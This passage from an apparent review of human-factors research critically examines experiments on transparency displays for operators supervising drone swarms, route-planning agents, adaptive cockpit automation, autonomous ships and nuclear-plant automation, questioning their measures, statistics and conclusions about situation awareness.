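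Practice might explain some of the 26-point difference. The Vanderbilt participants also completed a trial with a third model, M1, just before or just after M2, so some had done an extra trial before M2 and all had done one before M3. The questions also differed slightly. The published counts imply that under M3 each Vanderbilt participant answered five comprehension probes and each Oregon participant answered four. These differences seem unlikely to account for all 26 points, but the data aren't enough to determine how much is due to the display.

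Neither experiment included a group without the extra information. Everyone had pop-ups, colour codes and system messages, so the results compare two ways of making the drones visible and can't show whether operators would have known less with only a map.

Roundtree and colleagues also call the summary display more transparent because people of different abilities did about equally well with it. People with better spatial reasoning answered slightly more probes correctly with the individual display (correlations of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the level and model), but not with the summary display. However, most people scored around 90% with the summary display, so scores varied little and any relationship with ability would be hard to detect. The researchers measured working memory only at Oregon State, so they couldn't compare the displays on that.

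### What they chose and what they abandoned

When the two displays were compared, better awareness did go with better decisions. With the individual display, the drones moved to the best available site in 75% of decisions under both models. With the summary display, they did so in 88% of decisions under M2 and 93% under M3.

Roundtree and colleagues also ran M2 without an operator, and it chose the best site about 74% of the time. People using the individual display made decisions faster (4.3 minutes on average, against 4.8 without an operator) but improved accuracy by only about one point, while people using the summary display improved it by about 14 points. Oddly, the March paper reports even the one-point gain as highly significant, probably because the test compared single decisions, each scored 0 or 100, with percentages from whole simulation runs.

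People with the summary display chose slightly better under M3 than under M2, but they were significantly worse at the part of situation awareness that involves projecting what will happen next (77% against 90%). They also took longer, 5.3 minutes per decision against 4.0. Under M3, an operator can compare the sites, pick the best and push the drones towards it without being able to predict much about how support will change.

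Operators were supposed to use the abandon command to discard poor sites, but they often used it on the best one. In *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024) define the rate of this apparent error as the best site's share of all the sites abandoned in a trial. Under M2, the rate was 32% with the individual display and 44% with the summary display. Under M3, it was 19% and 21%. The display with the highest awareness scores and the most accurate choices therefore also had the highest error rate, though the difference between displays was not significant. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the green patch showing a site's value was too small on the summary display to stand out.

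Some of these abandonments may have been justified. Operators were told to keep the groups apart, so one who sees that group I is about to take an excellent site has good reason to make group II abandon it. The measure doesn't distinguish this from carelessness. It also seems to rest on few events per person, and under M2 individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Roundtree and colleagues concluded in September that M3 gave operators better comprehension because it involved them more in the decisions. Operators did give more investigate commands per decision under M3 than under M2, 8.7 against 2.1 with the individual display and 4.7 against 1.8 with the summary display. The explanation is plausible, since an operator who has to build support for a site must keep checking which sites are good.

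The evidence for better comprehension, however, is mostly that operators abandoned fewer of the best sites and rated their own understanding higher. Comprehension probes showed no significant difference between the models. Probe scores fell by seven points with the individual display and rose by three with the summary display. At the end of the experiment, participants also ranked the models by how well they understood them, but the paper lists M3 first in its table and M2 first in its text.

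Everyone also used M3 last. The researchers chose this order so that habits from M3 wouldn't carry over to M2, but they concede it may have biased people's ratings against M2. By the time participants reached M3, they had practised the commands and learned what a good site looked like, and practice alone could have led them to abandon fewer of the best sites. Half of the participants would have had to start with M3 to separate the effect of practice from that of involvement.

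### Clicks as evidence of justification

The team's fifth hypothesis, as worded in September, was that operators using M2 with the summary display would be able to justify their actions accurately. But nobody asked the operators for their reasons. The researchers inferred justification from what operators clicked on, whether a site's pop-up was open when they abandoned the site, and whether that site was the best one. They argued that operators may have used the information in the pop-ups to justify their commands.

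Click records can at least expose a false account. If an operator says she dropped a site because exactly 4% of the group supported it, but she never opened the window showing that figure, she is probably rationalising. If she did open the window, that is much weaker evidence that her account is true.

The next table shows how often operators had a site's pop-up open when they abandoned that site, and the share of abandonments that involved the best site.

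| Display and model | Pop-up open when abandoning | Best site's share of abandonments |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, M2 | 24% | 32% |
| Summary, M2 | 34% | 44% |
| Individual, M3 | 8% | 19% |
| Summary, M3 | 27% | 21% |

Operators mostly abandoned sites with the pop-up closed, but they could still have had good reasons. The usual reason to abandon a site is its low value, which its colour always showed, whereas the pop-up showed its support. An operator could therefore reject a pale green site for its low value without opening the pop-up. Opening it doesn't show that an operator had a good reason either, since someone could read the exact level of support for the best site and abandon it anyway.

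The best site made up the largest share of abandonments in the condition with the most pop-ups open. Four averages are too few to establish a relationship, but these don't support the idea that an open pop-up indicates a well-founded decision.

The researchers also examined whether pop-up use correlated with correct answers to probes. With the individual display and M2, the number of right-clicks on sites in the 15 seconds before a comprehension probe correlated with accuracy at 0.37. This was the strongest such correlation, and they class it as weak. With the same display under M3, these clicks did not correlate with comprehension. With the summary display, they did not correlate with comprehension under either model, and under M3 people who clicked more did slightly worse on perception probes (−0.24).

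Even the 0.37 correlation is hard to interpret. In March, Roundtree and colleagues took it to mean that fewer clicks went with better comprehension, but in September they said more clicks did. The September reading is right, because the correlation is positive. But a right-click closes a pop-up as well as opening it, so someone who clicks twice may end up with no pop-up on the screen. Two thirds of the prepared questions depended on numbers in the pop-ups, so some correlation would be expected anyway, because operators with the right pop-up open could see the answer.

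There are also statistical reasons for doubt. Clicks on sites were measured at three moments around each probe and compared with four awareness scores (one for each of three levels and one overall) in four combinations of display and model, which gives up to 48 correlations. Two or three of these would pass the usual threshold by chance, and the papers test many other measures in the same way without mentioning a correction. The correlation of 0.37 passed a stricter threshold, but it is based on about 112 answers from 28 people. The test treated those answers as independent, so a few diligent participants who clicked often and answered well would each count four times.

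Both papers reject the hypothesis about justification because the clicks and abandonments did not favour the combination the researchers had expected to do best. This leaves open whether operators could have given good reasons if asked. In September the team nonetheless described some of the operators' clicks as "accurate and justified", although a click cannot show that the operator had good reasons for it. The simulator stored the value and support of every site, so the researchers could easily have asked for reasons after a few of the commands and checked them against the log.

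When a hub moved, a few drones sometimes got lost and stayed behind. Drones received commands only inside the hub, so the lost ones missed the command to abandon a site and could go on visiting it. The pop-up then showed a little support for a site the operator had already ruled out. The researchers think some operators repeated the command because they thought it had failed, though one command was enough. The researchers treat this finding as a usability problem, but it bears on justification more directly than any of the click counts.

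Such an operator could honestly justify the second command by saying that the screen still showed support above zero. This was true, and she could see it at the time, but it was irrelevant because the support came from stragglers that no command could reach. Nothing on the display indicated this.

Roundtree and colleagues suggest two remedies. The display could show zero support as soon as the operator abandons a site, which is what she expects to see, or it could report how many drones are lost. Either would probably stop the repeated commands. But the first puts an inaccurate number on the screen, and an operator who later cites it to an investigator will be giving a false reason. Reporting the lost drones keeps the number accurate and explains it.

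### Predicting what the drones will do

The experiments measured predictability using the projection probes and the time between a group's commitment to a site, at 30% support, and the operator's decide command. The reasoning for the second measure was that an operator who sees a decision coming will act on it sooner.

Which model was more predictable depends on the measure. People answered more projection probes correctly under M2 with either display, though the difference was significant only for the summary display. But they gave the decide command faster under M3, after about 35 seconds compared with 40 under M2.

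The probes are the better guide, because the timing measure makes little sense for M2. Under M2 the group moves on its own once support reaches 50%, so an operator who predicts this perfectly has no need to press anything. Under M3 the group doesn't move until she orders it to, so she waits for the moment when she can. Roundtree and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the comparison. They suggest that M2 was easier to predict because it went for the most valuable site, as people expected. If so, operators may have been predicting from a general rule rather than from what the display showed about a particular group.

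In earlier swarm displays, forecasts had helped operators with a simpler problem, the movement of the robots. Roundtree and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Philip Walker and colleagues in which operators steered a swarm over a delayed connection. The delay made the swarm harder to control, but operators whose display showed each robot's predicted position 20 seconds ahead performed as well as operators with no delay.

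In a 2016 experiment by Walker's group, people predicted a swarm's future state from one of four displays. They were most accurate when the display showed every robot or just an ellipse representing the whole swarm, and less accurate when it showed only selected "leader" robots. A summary can therefore support prediction if it keeps the features that matter for that prediction. To show where a group would probably go, other designers drew a ring around a hub and stretched it in the direction that was gaining support.

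In the site-choosing task, the operator must predict a decision that forms over several minutes, and movement on the map is only a clue to it. The March paper proposed adding arrows pointing to the site with the most support, or marking where the hub was likely to end up.

Bhagat Smith and colleagues built similar displays four years later and tested two versions on 25 people. In both, the hub's icon became a progress bar that filled towards the 50% line, and a large red X covered each abandoned site. The simple version added a symbol showing whether a command would help, hurt or make no difference. The informed version predicted how much the command would change support for the leading site, and how likely the group was to choose the most valuable site it knew of.

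The best site accounted for 44% of abandonments with the 2020 summary display, 13% with the informed version and 7% with the simple one. Repeated abandon commands almost disappeared. The proportion of correct choices barely changed, from 88% with the summary display to 90% with the informed version and 89% with the simple one.

The drop in the share of abandoned sites that were the best available is less impressive than it looks, because operators used the abandon command far more with the new displays. They used it about 1.3 times per decision with the informed version and 1.0 with the simple one, against 0.1 with the old display. An operator who abandons nine poor sites and one excellent one has a rate of 10%, while an operator who abandons one of each has a rate of 50%, but both have abandoned one excellent site. Multiplying the average rate by the average number of uses gives roughly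 0.17 best sites abandoned per decision with the informed version, 0.07 with the simple version and 0.04 with the old display. The figure for the old display is probably too low, because other counts in the September paper imply at least twice as many abandonments, but doubling it would only bring it level with the simple version.

The comparison with 2020 also involves different people, and the progress bar, the red X and the forecasts were all introduced together, so it cannot show which of them changed the operators' behaviour. The comparison between the two new versions is sounder because the same people used both. More detailed forecasts did not clearly help. Accuracy did not differ significantly, and on hard problems, the best site made up a significantly larger share of abandonments with the informed version than with the simple one.

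Both versions also came close to recommending actions to the operator. The informed display showed the most valuable site the group had found, and the simple display put a tick beside a helpful command. The tick came from a basic rule based on which sites had the highest and lowest values. An operator who knew the rule could explain that she dropped a site because it was the worst one available, while an operator who didn't could make the same correct choice but give only the tick as her reason.

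## Laboratory experiments that add reasons and predictions step by step

The swarm experiments had no comparison group without the extra information, but another set of experiments, which began to appear around 2014, includes one. The researchers keep the task and the agent the same, show some people a bare display, and show others the same display with the agent's reasons and then its predictions added.

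### How the design works

About half of these experiments build their displays on the SAT model. In one, described in van de Merwe and colleagues' review of 17 experiments, people worked with an agent that planned tasks for unmanned vehicles. The simplest display gave only basic information about each plan, a fuller one added the agent's rationale, and the fullest also included projections and their uncertainty. If people answer more SA probes correctly with each step, the added information presumably helped.

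All 17 experiments add information cumulatively, which makes bad results hard to interpret. Everyone who sees the predictions also sees the reasons, so if they do worse, the predictions may be confusing or the screen may have too much on it. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry may need predictions without reasons, but none of the experiments includes that condition. Testing their suggestion would take four groups: neither, reasons only, predictions only, and both.

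### Watching a robot in a squad

The US Army Research Laboratory, where the SAT model originated, applied the design to a ground robot that travels with a group of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested 45 college students, 15 with each display. The students watched an icon of the robot move across a map and answered eight probe questions, each asked 18 times over six scenarios.

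The status display had four icons, each green, yellow or red, for the robot's resources (perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications). The zone display added red areas to the map for hazards such as shelling, radio jamming and rough ground, and green areas for places that would help the robot. The forecast display kept the zones, faded the ones the robot was uncertain about, and added icons for the resources the robot predicted it would have left at the end of the route.

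The zones, which were meant to supply the robot's reasoning, explained why a resource had dropped but not why the robot went where it did, because its path was fixed in advance.

| Probe | Status | Zones | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
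| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

Boyce and colleagues report in their abstract that the probes showed no significant differences between the displays. An overall test on the top four probes in the table was significant (p = 0.014, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 14 times in 1,000 if the displays had no effect), but no comparison between particular displays was. Average scores on those four probes were almost identical, at 78%, 78% and 76%. The status group was best at naming the green resources, and the zone group was best at saying which had last fallen. These results aren't evidence that more information produced more awareness.

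Only the probe in the bottom row asked for a reason. Boyce and colleagues left it out of the three-way comparison, along with two probes about hazards, because the status display didn't show the zones. This was fair to the status group, but it removed the questions the zones were most likely to help with. Including them wouldn't have been very informative either, because the gap between 31% and 86% mostly shows that people can read an answer off a screen.

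The correct answer for people with the status display was "I don't know". If the scoring counted that answer as correct, the 31% means that people in this group usually named a cause that nothing on their screen supported, and so rationalised the robot's actions in a small way.

Adding forecasts to the zones had no measurable effect (p = 0.978 across six probes). This is not very surprising, because none of the eight probes was about what would happen next. The students also seem to have ignored the forecasts. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display the students had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 people in the forecast group named the current status icons, and nobody named the forecast icons or the uncertainty markings.

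Trust rose a little in the zone group, whose score on one questionnaire went from 57.2 before the task to 60.7 after it, while the other two groups' scores fell slightly. This pattern was just significant (p = 0.045), but again no comparison between particular displays was significant, and another trust questionnaire given before and after the task showed no such pattern. The study could not show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the students only watched the robot and never had to rely on it. Boyce and colleagues thought the study was best treated as a pilot because it had 15 people per group.

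### Deciding whether to take RoboLeader's detour

People who only watch a robot have little use for its reasons. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had participants make decisions while supervising a convoy of three vehicles driving through a simulated city. Map icons marked possible dangers along the route, such as a roadside bomb, a sniper or dense fog, and a commander messaged them about whether a danger was real or had cleared. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour six times in each of three half-hour missions, and participants accepted or rejected each suggestion. They also had to spot threats on the vehicles' cameras and answer 18 situation awareness probes per mission.

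RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. A fair test of explanations requires that operators be able to catch such errors, and here they could if they remembered the commander's messages.

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each, 20 per display, with an average age of about 21. One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as a potential roadside bomb. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the report behind the reason. The usual design adds a prediction at this last step instead of the age of a report.

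In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the original route, and participants were told that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed dangers on the detour too. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, which listed every danger and rated its importance as high, medium or low.

The table shows average results. The three columns on the right give points scored on the SA probes. Wrong answers evidently lost points, since some people's totals were negative.

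| Experiment and display | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 11.40 | 1.90 |
| 1, reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 13.15 | 3.85 |
| 1, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 3.85 | 11.20 | 6.15 |
| 2, no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.60 | 14.80 | 2.90 |
| 2, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 2.25 | 13.20 | 0.45 |
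| 2, reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 15.20 | 2.00 |

### A short reason helped, and its age did not

Wright and colleagues treat accepting wrong suggestions as complacency. In the first experiment, showing a short reason cut the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by about two thirds, from an average of 3.25 to 1.14 (p = 0.001). Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had no reasons on their display.

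RoboLeader's reason gave operators no new information, because an icon on the map already showed the danger. Perhaps seeing RoboLeader name the danger prompted them to recall whether the commander had just cleared it.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement, with wrong acceptances rising to 2.65 (p = 0.016 compared with the reason alone). Wright and colleagues think operators, who hadn't been told how to use the age, found it ambiguous and so deferred to RoboLeader. It's also possible that "one hour ago" made a warning seem recent and therefore credible. The researchers didn't ask participants how they had understood the times, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

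People who saw the report's age had the highest perception and projection scores in the first experiment, yet they accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as people who saw only the reason. Their perception scores were significantly higher than the reason-only group's (p = 0.019), while projection scores showed only an upward trend across the three displays (p = 0.041).

The perception probes asked about the surroundings, for example who was standing next to a truck the convoy had just passed. Wright and colleagues suspect that these operators were watching the street and attending less to the route decisions. These operators also trusted RoboLeader more than the reason-only group did (61.6 against 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, p = 0.029), so a designer who measured only trust and perception would have chosen the worse display.

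The comprehension probe was close to a request for justification. Shortly after each decision, the operator received the message "Why are you on your current route?" She selected from a list the dangers she was avoiding, or answered that the route was clear. Comprehension scores didn't differ significantly between displays in either experiment, so stating the agent's reasons did not measurably improve operators' ability to pick out the reasons for their route.

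This is weak evidence about justification, because the list supplied the reasons. An operator who had accepted a detour without thinking could still have selected the danger shown on the map. Since everyone had the same icons, the groups that received RoboLeader's reasons had little extra information.

### More information about the roads

In the second experiment, the reasons had no significant effect on complacency. People who saw no reasons accepted only 1.00 wrong suggestion on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. Showing the dangers on the detour apparently prevented more wrong acceptances than explaining RoboLeader's reasoning had.

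But the same operators rejected 3.75 of the 12 right suggestions, up from 0.85. They had become more willing to reject any advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. With each of the three displays, operators averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18. Accepting every suggestion would have resulted in 12.

Wright and colleagues conclude that adding the age of the reports encouraged complacency again. Average wrong acceptances rose from 0.90 to 1.50, but the rise was not significant. They also base their conclusion on decision times. With the reason alone, wrong acceptances took longer than correct rejections (14.4 seconds against 11.3), which they interpret as people thinking hard and getting it wrong. With the age added, the two took about the same time, which they interpret as complacency.

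Neither inference is strong. The three-second difference was not significant. In the first experiment, the fastest wrong acceptances, at 6.1 seconds, came from people who saw the reason alone, the group that Wright and colleagues consider the least complacent. If quick wrong answers are a sign of complacency in one experiment, they should be in the other too.

None of the awareness scores differed significantly between displays in the second experiment, so it did not replicate the first experiment's results for perception and projection. Comprehension scores were mostly higher than in the first experiment, probably because the longer lists of dangers offered more points. Nobody in the first experiment scored above 18, while some people in the second scored as high as 25. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that operators learn more from information about the world than from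 information about the agent.

Explanations may also help some people more than others. In the second experiment, people who did well on a test of spatial orientation had much higher comprehension scores than the rest when the display gave reasons, but not when it didn't. To use the reasons, operators had to match a line of text to several icons on a map, which may have been harder for people with weaker spatial orientation. However, the gap did not differ significantly between displays, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

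### Where awareness rose

An experiment on helicopter crews working with drones supports the SAT model more strongly. Participants checked an agent's proposed plans for a drone mission and looked for violations of constraints they had received earlier. The more transparent displays added symbols for the agent's reasoning (such as the events that justified its intervention), projected outcomes and uncertainty. SAGAT scores rose, participants judged the plans faster, and workload did not increase.

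This was also the experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review in which SART scores showed no benefit. An operator who has learned to spot a bad plan may not feel more aware than before, particularly if she now notices how much can go wrong.

The review's database search returned 1,575 different papers, of which 17 met the criteria. The oldest of the 17 appeared in 2014, and the search ended in January 2021, so the review covers the years before operators began supervising language-model agents. Slightly more than half of the experiments were military.

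Of the nine experiments that measured SA, five found that transparency improved it on at least one measure, four found no effect, and none found a reduction. In two of the five, the improvement depended on how the researchers measured SA or presented the information.

The reviewers sorted the experiments by what the operator had to do. Their descriptions of the nine that measured SA give the following tally.

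| Operator's task | Measured SA | Found some improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 1 | 1 |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 4 | 3 |
| Monitor only | 4 | 1 |

Of the six experiments that asked people to respond to proposals, only the helicopter study measured awareness. This is a serious gap, because the reviewers found some of their clearest benefits for decisions in these experiments. Without a measure of awareness, we can't credit a display's improvement in decisions to better comprehension.

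### Why the results differ

The tally suggests that transparency helps people who have something to do. An operator who may have to take over has a reason to study the display, while someone who only watches can ignore most of it, as the students seem to have done with the squad robot's forecasts. But the numbers are tiny, and two of the three successes in the supervising group are papers by the same team about the same kind of drone task. RoboLeader also doesn't fit the pattern well, because its operators had 18 decisions to make and explanations still didn't reliably raise their awareness.

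A better explanation is that added information has to be new to the operator to improve awareness. In the two drone papers, the aircraft showed its previous, present or projected flight path, or told operators which functions it could still manage and which they had to take over. Operators had no other easy way of knowing this, and their awareness improved. In another experiment, a simple robot on a track already reported which way it was turning and which obstacle it had seen. The more transparent version added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision". Most people would have guessed that, and awareness did not change. RoboLeader's reasons likewise repeated what an icon on the map already showed.

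The probes also have to cover the added information. The squad robot's forecast display could hardly have raised scores on questions about the present, and RoboLeader's explanations were not directly relevant to who was standing beside a truck.

Van de Merwe and colleagues put more weight on how well new information fits into the operator's existing display. In the nuclear control-room experiment that found no gain on a process-overview measure, the new displays were on separate screens. Operators also became worse at detecting and checking events, perhaps because those screens drew their attention away from the plant. Integrating the information is sensible but not enough by itself. The squad robot's zones appeared on the same map as the robot, but scores on the probes that all three groups could answer did not rise.

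The choice of instrument explains the mixed results within the helicopter study, but not the pattern across the experiments. If SART were simply insensitive, one of the nuclear experiments would not have found an improvement with it. Boyce and colleagues and Wright and colleagues used probes with checkable answers and still found little improvement.

Many of the experiments were also too small to detect a moderate benefit. Samples in the review ranged from 10 to 176 people. With 15 people per display, as in the squad robot study, a comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. With a difference that large, the average person using the better display would outscore 84% of those using the worse one. The rise in complacency in the second RoboLeader experiment was a little under half a standard deviation.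 Detecting a difference of that size would take nearly 80 people per display, and the experiment had 20.

A finding of "no effect" can therefore be consistent with a large benefit. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who were given reasons scored 1.75 points higher on comprehension than people who were not. Given the spread of the scores, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.2. The average score was about 11, so a gain of four points would matter a great deal to a designer.

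Small samples can also exaggerate the successes, because only a large difference reaches significance in a small study, and journals tend to prefer significant results. The review accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so its 17 studies include neither of the Army technical reports described here. Some of the papers gave few statistics or none, and the reviewers could not calculate an average effect. A count of five against four gives a study of 10 people the same weight as a study of 176.

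Finally, most of the participants were not operators. Twelve of the 17 experiments (71%) used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers. The other two were one experiment with airline pilots and one set with licensed nuclear operators. This could bias the results in either direction, because a professional may already know a reason that a student learns from the display, or may be able to use a reason that means nothing to a student.

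## Experiments and accident evidence from trained professionals

Experiments with working pilots, navigators and reactor operators are rarer than experiments with students, and most are small, but they give better evidence of what a display adds for professionals.

### Army aviators with four tasks at once

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They pressed a button when a warning light came on, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level.

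An automated system could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set its scores at 80% to 85%, slightly better than a novice would manage, so handing everything over was not always wise. The system used a model of every possible combination of tasks to keep a running estimate of how busy the aviator was. It moved to take a task away when the estimate rose above an upper limit and to give one back when the estimate fell below a lower limit.

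In half of the runs, a panel showed the workload estimate for the last ten seconds, a forecast for the next five, and the two limits, so an aviator could see why a takeover was coming. In the other half, the panel was hidden and only a row of switches remained. The panel also gave aviators some control over how the system made its decisions.

The handover was either voluntary or forced. In a voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handover, the system took or returned the task without the aviator's approval, and the aviator could not overrule it. Every aviator completed a ten-minute run with each of the four combinations, in varying order.

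The simulation froze during each run so the aviators could answer SAGAT questions. For example, they were asked for the current state of the warning lights (perception), which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round (comprehension), and how many seconds remained until the next workload rating (projection). The table gives their average scores, where 1 is perfect, and their SART ratings of their own understanding on a seven-point scale.

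| Panel and handover | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 4.46 |
| Hidden, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 4.22 |
| Shown, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 4.33 |
| Shown, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 4.43 |

Comprehension was lower with the panel (p = 0.006), although it fell by only 0.03 when aviators controlled the handover themselves. Projection was much higher with the panel (p < 0.001), and the self-ratings hardly changed.

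### A summary that contradicts its own table

In their summary, Vogl and colleagues report the opposite result for projection. They write that aviators had better comprehension and projection when the panel was hidden, and they recommend hiding such panels by default in demanding flight. They repeat this in their discussion, but in their conclusion they say the panel supported projection. The significance tests can't resolve this contradiction because they show only that projection differed, not in which direction.

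The most likely explanation is that the researchers misread a sign. They looked for the weighted mix of awareness measures that best separated runs with the panel from runs without it. Runs without the panel scored higher, and they interpreted a high score as good. But projection has a negative weight (−2.03), so a high score goes with poor projection, as the table shows.

The table may also be wrong. Some questions had numerical answers, which Vogl and colleagues say they scored by how far each answer was from the correct value. If they forgot to reverse those scores, a high number for projection would mean a bad answer. However, they state that higher values mean better awareness on every measure.

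The size of the gain is doubtful. With the panel hidden and handovers forced, projection scores averaged 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A spread that wide is possible only if nearly everyone scored either 0 or 1, and the figures fit 5 of the 24 aviators getting full marks and the other 19 getting nothing. In the other three combinations, the standard deviations were only 0.14 to 0.24. The aviators therefore seem to have faced a different kind of question in the first combination, or perhaps just a single question, and the jump from 0.21 to 0.72 may have little to do with the panel. The rise from 0.36 to 0.54 under voluntary handover doesn't have this problem and is the better estimate.

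The main workload finding seems to have the same flaw. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload, mostly because it made aviators worse at multitasking. But their table lists multitasking efficiency with the sign reversed, so higher numbers mean more workload. With the sign restored, efficiency was higher with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without it (0.62 and 0.64). The aviators' own workload ratings did not differ significantly.

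If the table is right, the panel slightly reduced aviators' comprehension, probably helped them project what would happen next, and did not overload them. These results are a weak basis for hiding the panel, but the comprehension loss deserves attention because it appeared in professionals and on a measure with checkable answers.

### Asking before taking over

The kind of handover affected comprehension more than the panel did. Averaged over both displays, voluntary handover raised comprehension by 0.20, while the panel lowered it by 0.08. But voluntary handover made no overall difference to projection, and perception was slightly but significantly lower with it, perhaps because aviators had to consider each suggestion while the lights and gauges kept changing.

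The comprehension gain may also be narrower than it looks. If the other comprehension questions were like the published example, they asked which tasks had been automated, which is obviously easier to remember for an aviator who flipped the switch herself. In voluntary runs, aviators used the automation only 9% to 15% of the time on average, and individual figures varied so widely that many must have hardly used it, so the right answer for them was often "none".

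Performance on the radio task supports voluntary handover more strongly. Average scores rose from 48 with forced handover to 62 with voluntary handover when there was no panel, and from 41 to 77 when there was one (p < 0.001). This may be because a forced handover could come in the middle of a message.

Aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated if they had agreed to the handover. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly, and aviators who had not agreed to the handover may have looked at the task to find out what had happened.

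Nobody asked the aviators to justify a handover. After a voluntary handover, an aviator has a decision to justify, whereas after a forced one she can only explain what the system did. But Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handover with the panel hidden, which leaves her little to explain her decision with. She could say that she felt overloaded or that the switch turned red. With the panel, she could add that the estimate had crossed its limit, and she could notice if the estimate didn't match how busy she was.

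### Ship navigators

Navigators supervising a collision-avoidance system benefited more clearly. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous ship's system displayed in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

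These displays were successors to the ones described earlier for the head-on meeting at sea. Their content came from observing and interviewing 11 navigators, according to the doctoral thesis that contains the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. The traffic was also realistic. In preparation, van de Merwe and colleagues had a navy-certified navigator build a pool of 70 traffic situations, and two other licensed navigators spent a day and a half checking whether each one was believable and as difficult as intended.

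One of the experiment's two factors was the complexity of the situation. In a simple situation, the ship could turn in any direction to avoid the other vessel. In a complex one, an obstacle such as a buoy or another ship close alongside blocked some of those directions.

Navigators' awareness improved with transparency, and their mental workload did not rise. Complex traffic generally lowered awareness and raised workload, regardless of what the display showed. With more transparency, however, navigators understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic.

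This makes sense if the display spared navigators some of the reasoning. In a complex situation, a navigator has to work out which manoeuvres are impossible before the system's choice looks sensible. With a ring showing where the ship has room to move, the navigator can see this at a glance. The result is more useful than an average gain across situations, because supervisors most need help when the obvious manoeuvre isn't available. As with other comprehension probes, though, part of the gain may come from navigators reading the system's reasons off the fuller displays.

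Navigators also took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers about using such displays where time is critical. At sea, where the display plans in six-minute steps, an operator usually has time for some extra reading. She may not have time if the system requests help at the last moment, or if she is supervising several ships.

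The experiment also tested only interpretation, since the navigators did not have to take over the ship. The situations in the pool included no technical failures or bad weather, and never more than one collision risk at a time. It is easier to understand a sound plan than to recognize an unsound one.

Professional experience probably helps most when the explanation is in terms the profession already uses. The navigators had one system to interpret, and its explanations concerned rules and traffic they had dealt with for years. The aviators had to divide their attention among four tasks, and the panel's explanations concerned a computed estimate of their own workload, which their cockpit experience had not prepared them for.

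### Nuclear crews

Experiments with licensed reactor operators had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reported three such experiments, all with operating crews in simulators of a full nuclear plant.

The displays in the first two experiments showed what small automatic devices throughout the plant were doing. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes the main types. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the plant's current state. Controllers hold a temperature or pressure steady, limitations and protections keep values within set bounds, and automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. When operators can't see what these devices are doing, they may know only that a valve has moved or that a pump won't start. Displaying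 this activity appeared to improve the crews' performance in both experiments.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own separate displays, and the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component-level automation, and that designers should be cautious about assuming it also works for automation that acts as an agent.

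The third experiment is almost certainly a 2009 study that Jamieson presented in Oslo. Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011) reproduces the slides. An automated agent took the plant from a cold start to 50% of full reactor power. One display showed the agent's goal, planned activities and current step, and another divided the start-up procedure into sectors so that the crew could follow its progress. If something went wrong, such as a fault in the steam supply to the turbine seals, the agent paused and held the plant steady until an operator fixed the problem and pressed "Continue".

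Operators found that the display gave a good overview and helped them predict what the agent would do, and it raised their trust in the automation. However, they complained that the agent's strategy became unclear when the agent paused. The display was therefore least useful when the crew had to step in, and most useful during normal running, when they had little to do.

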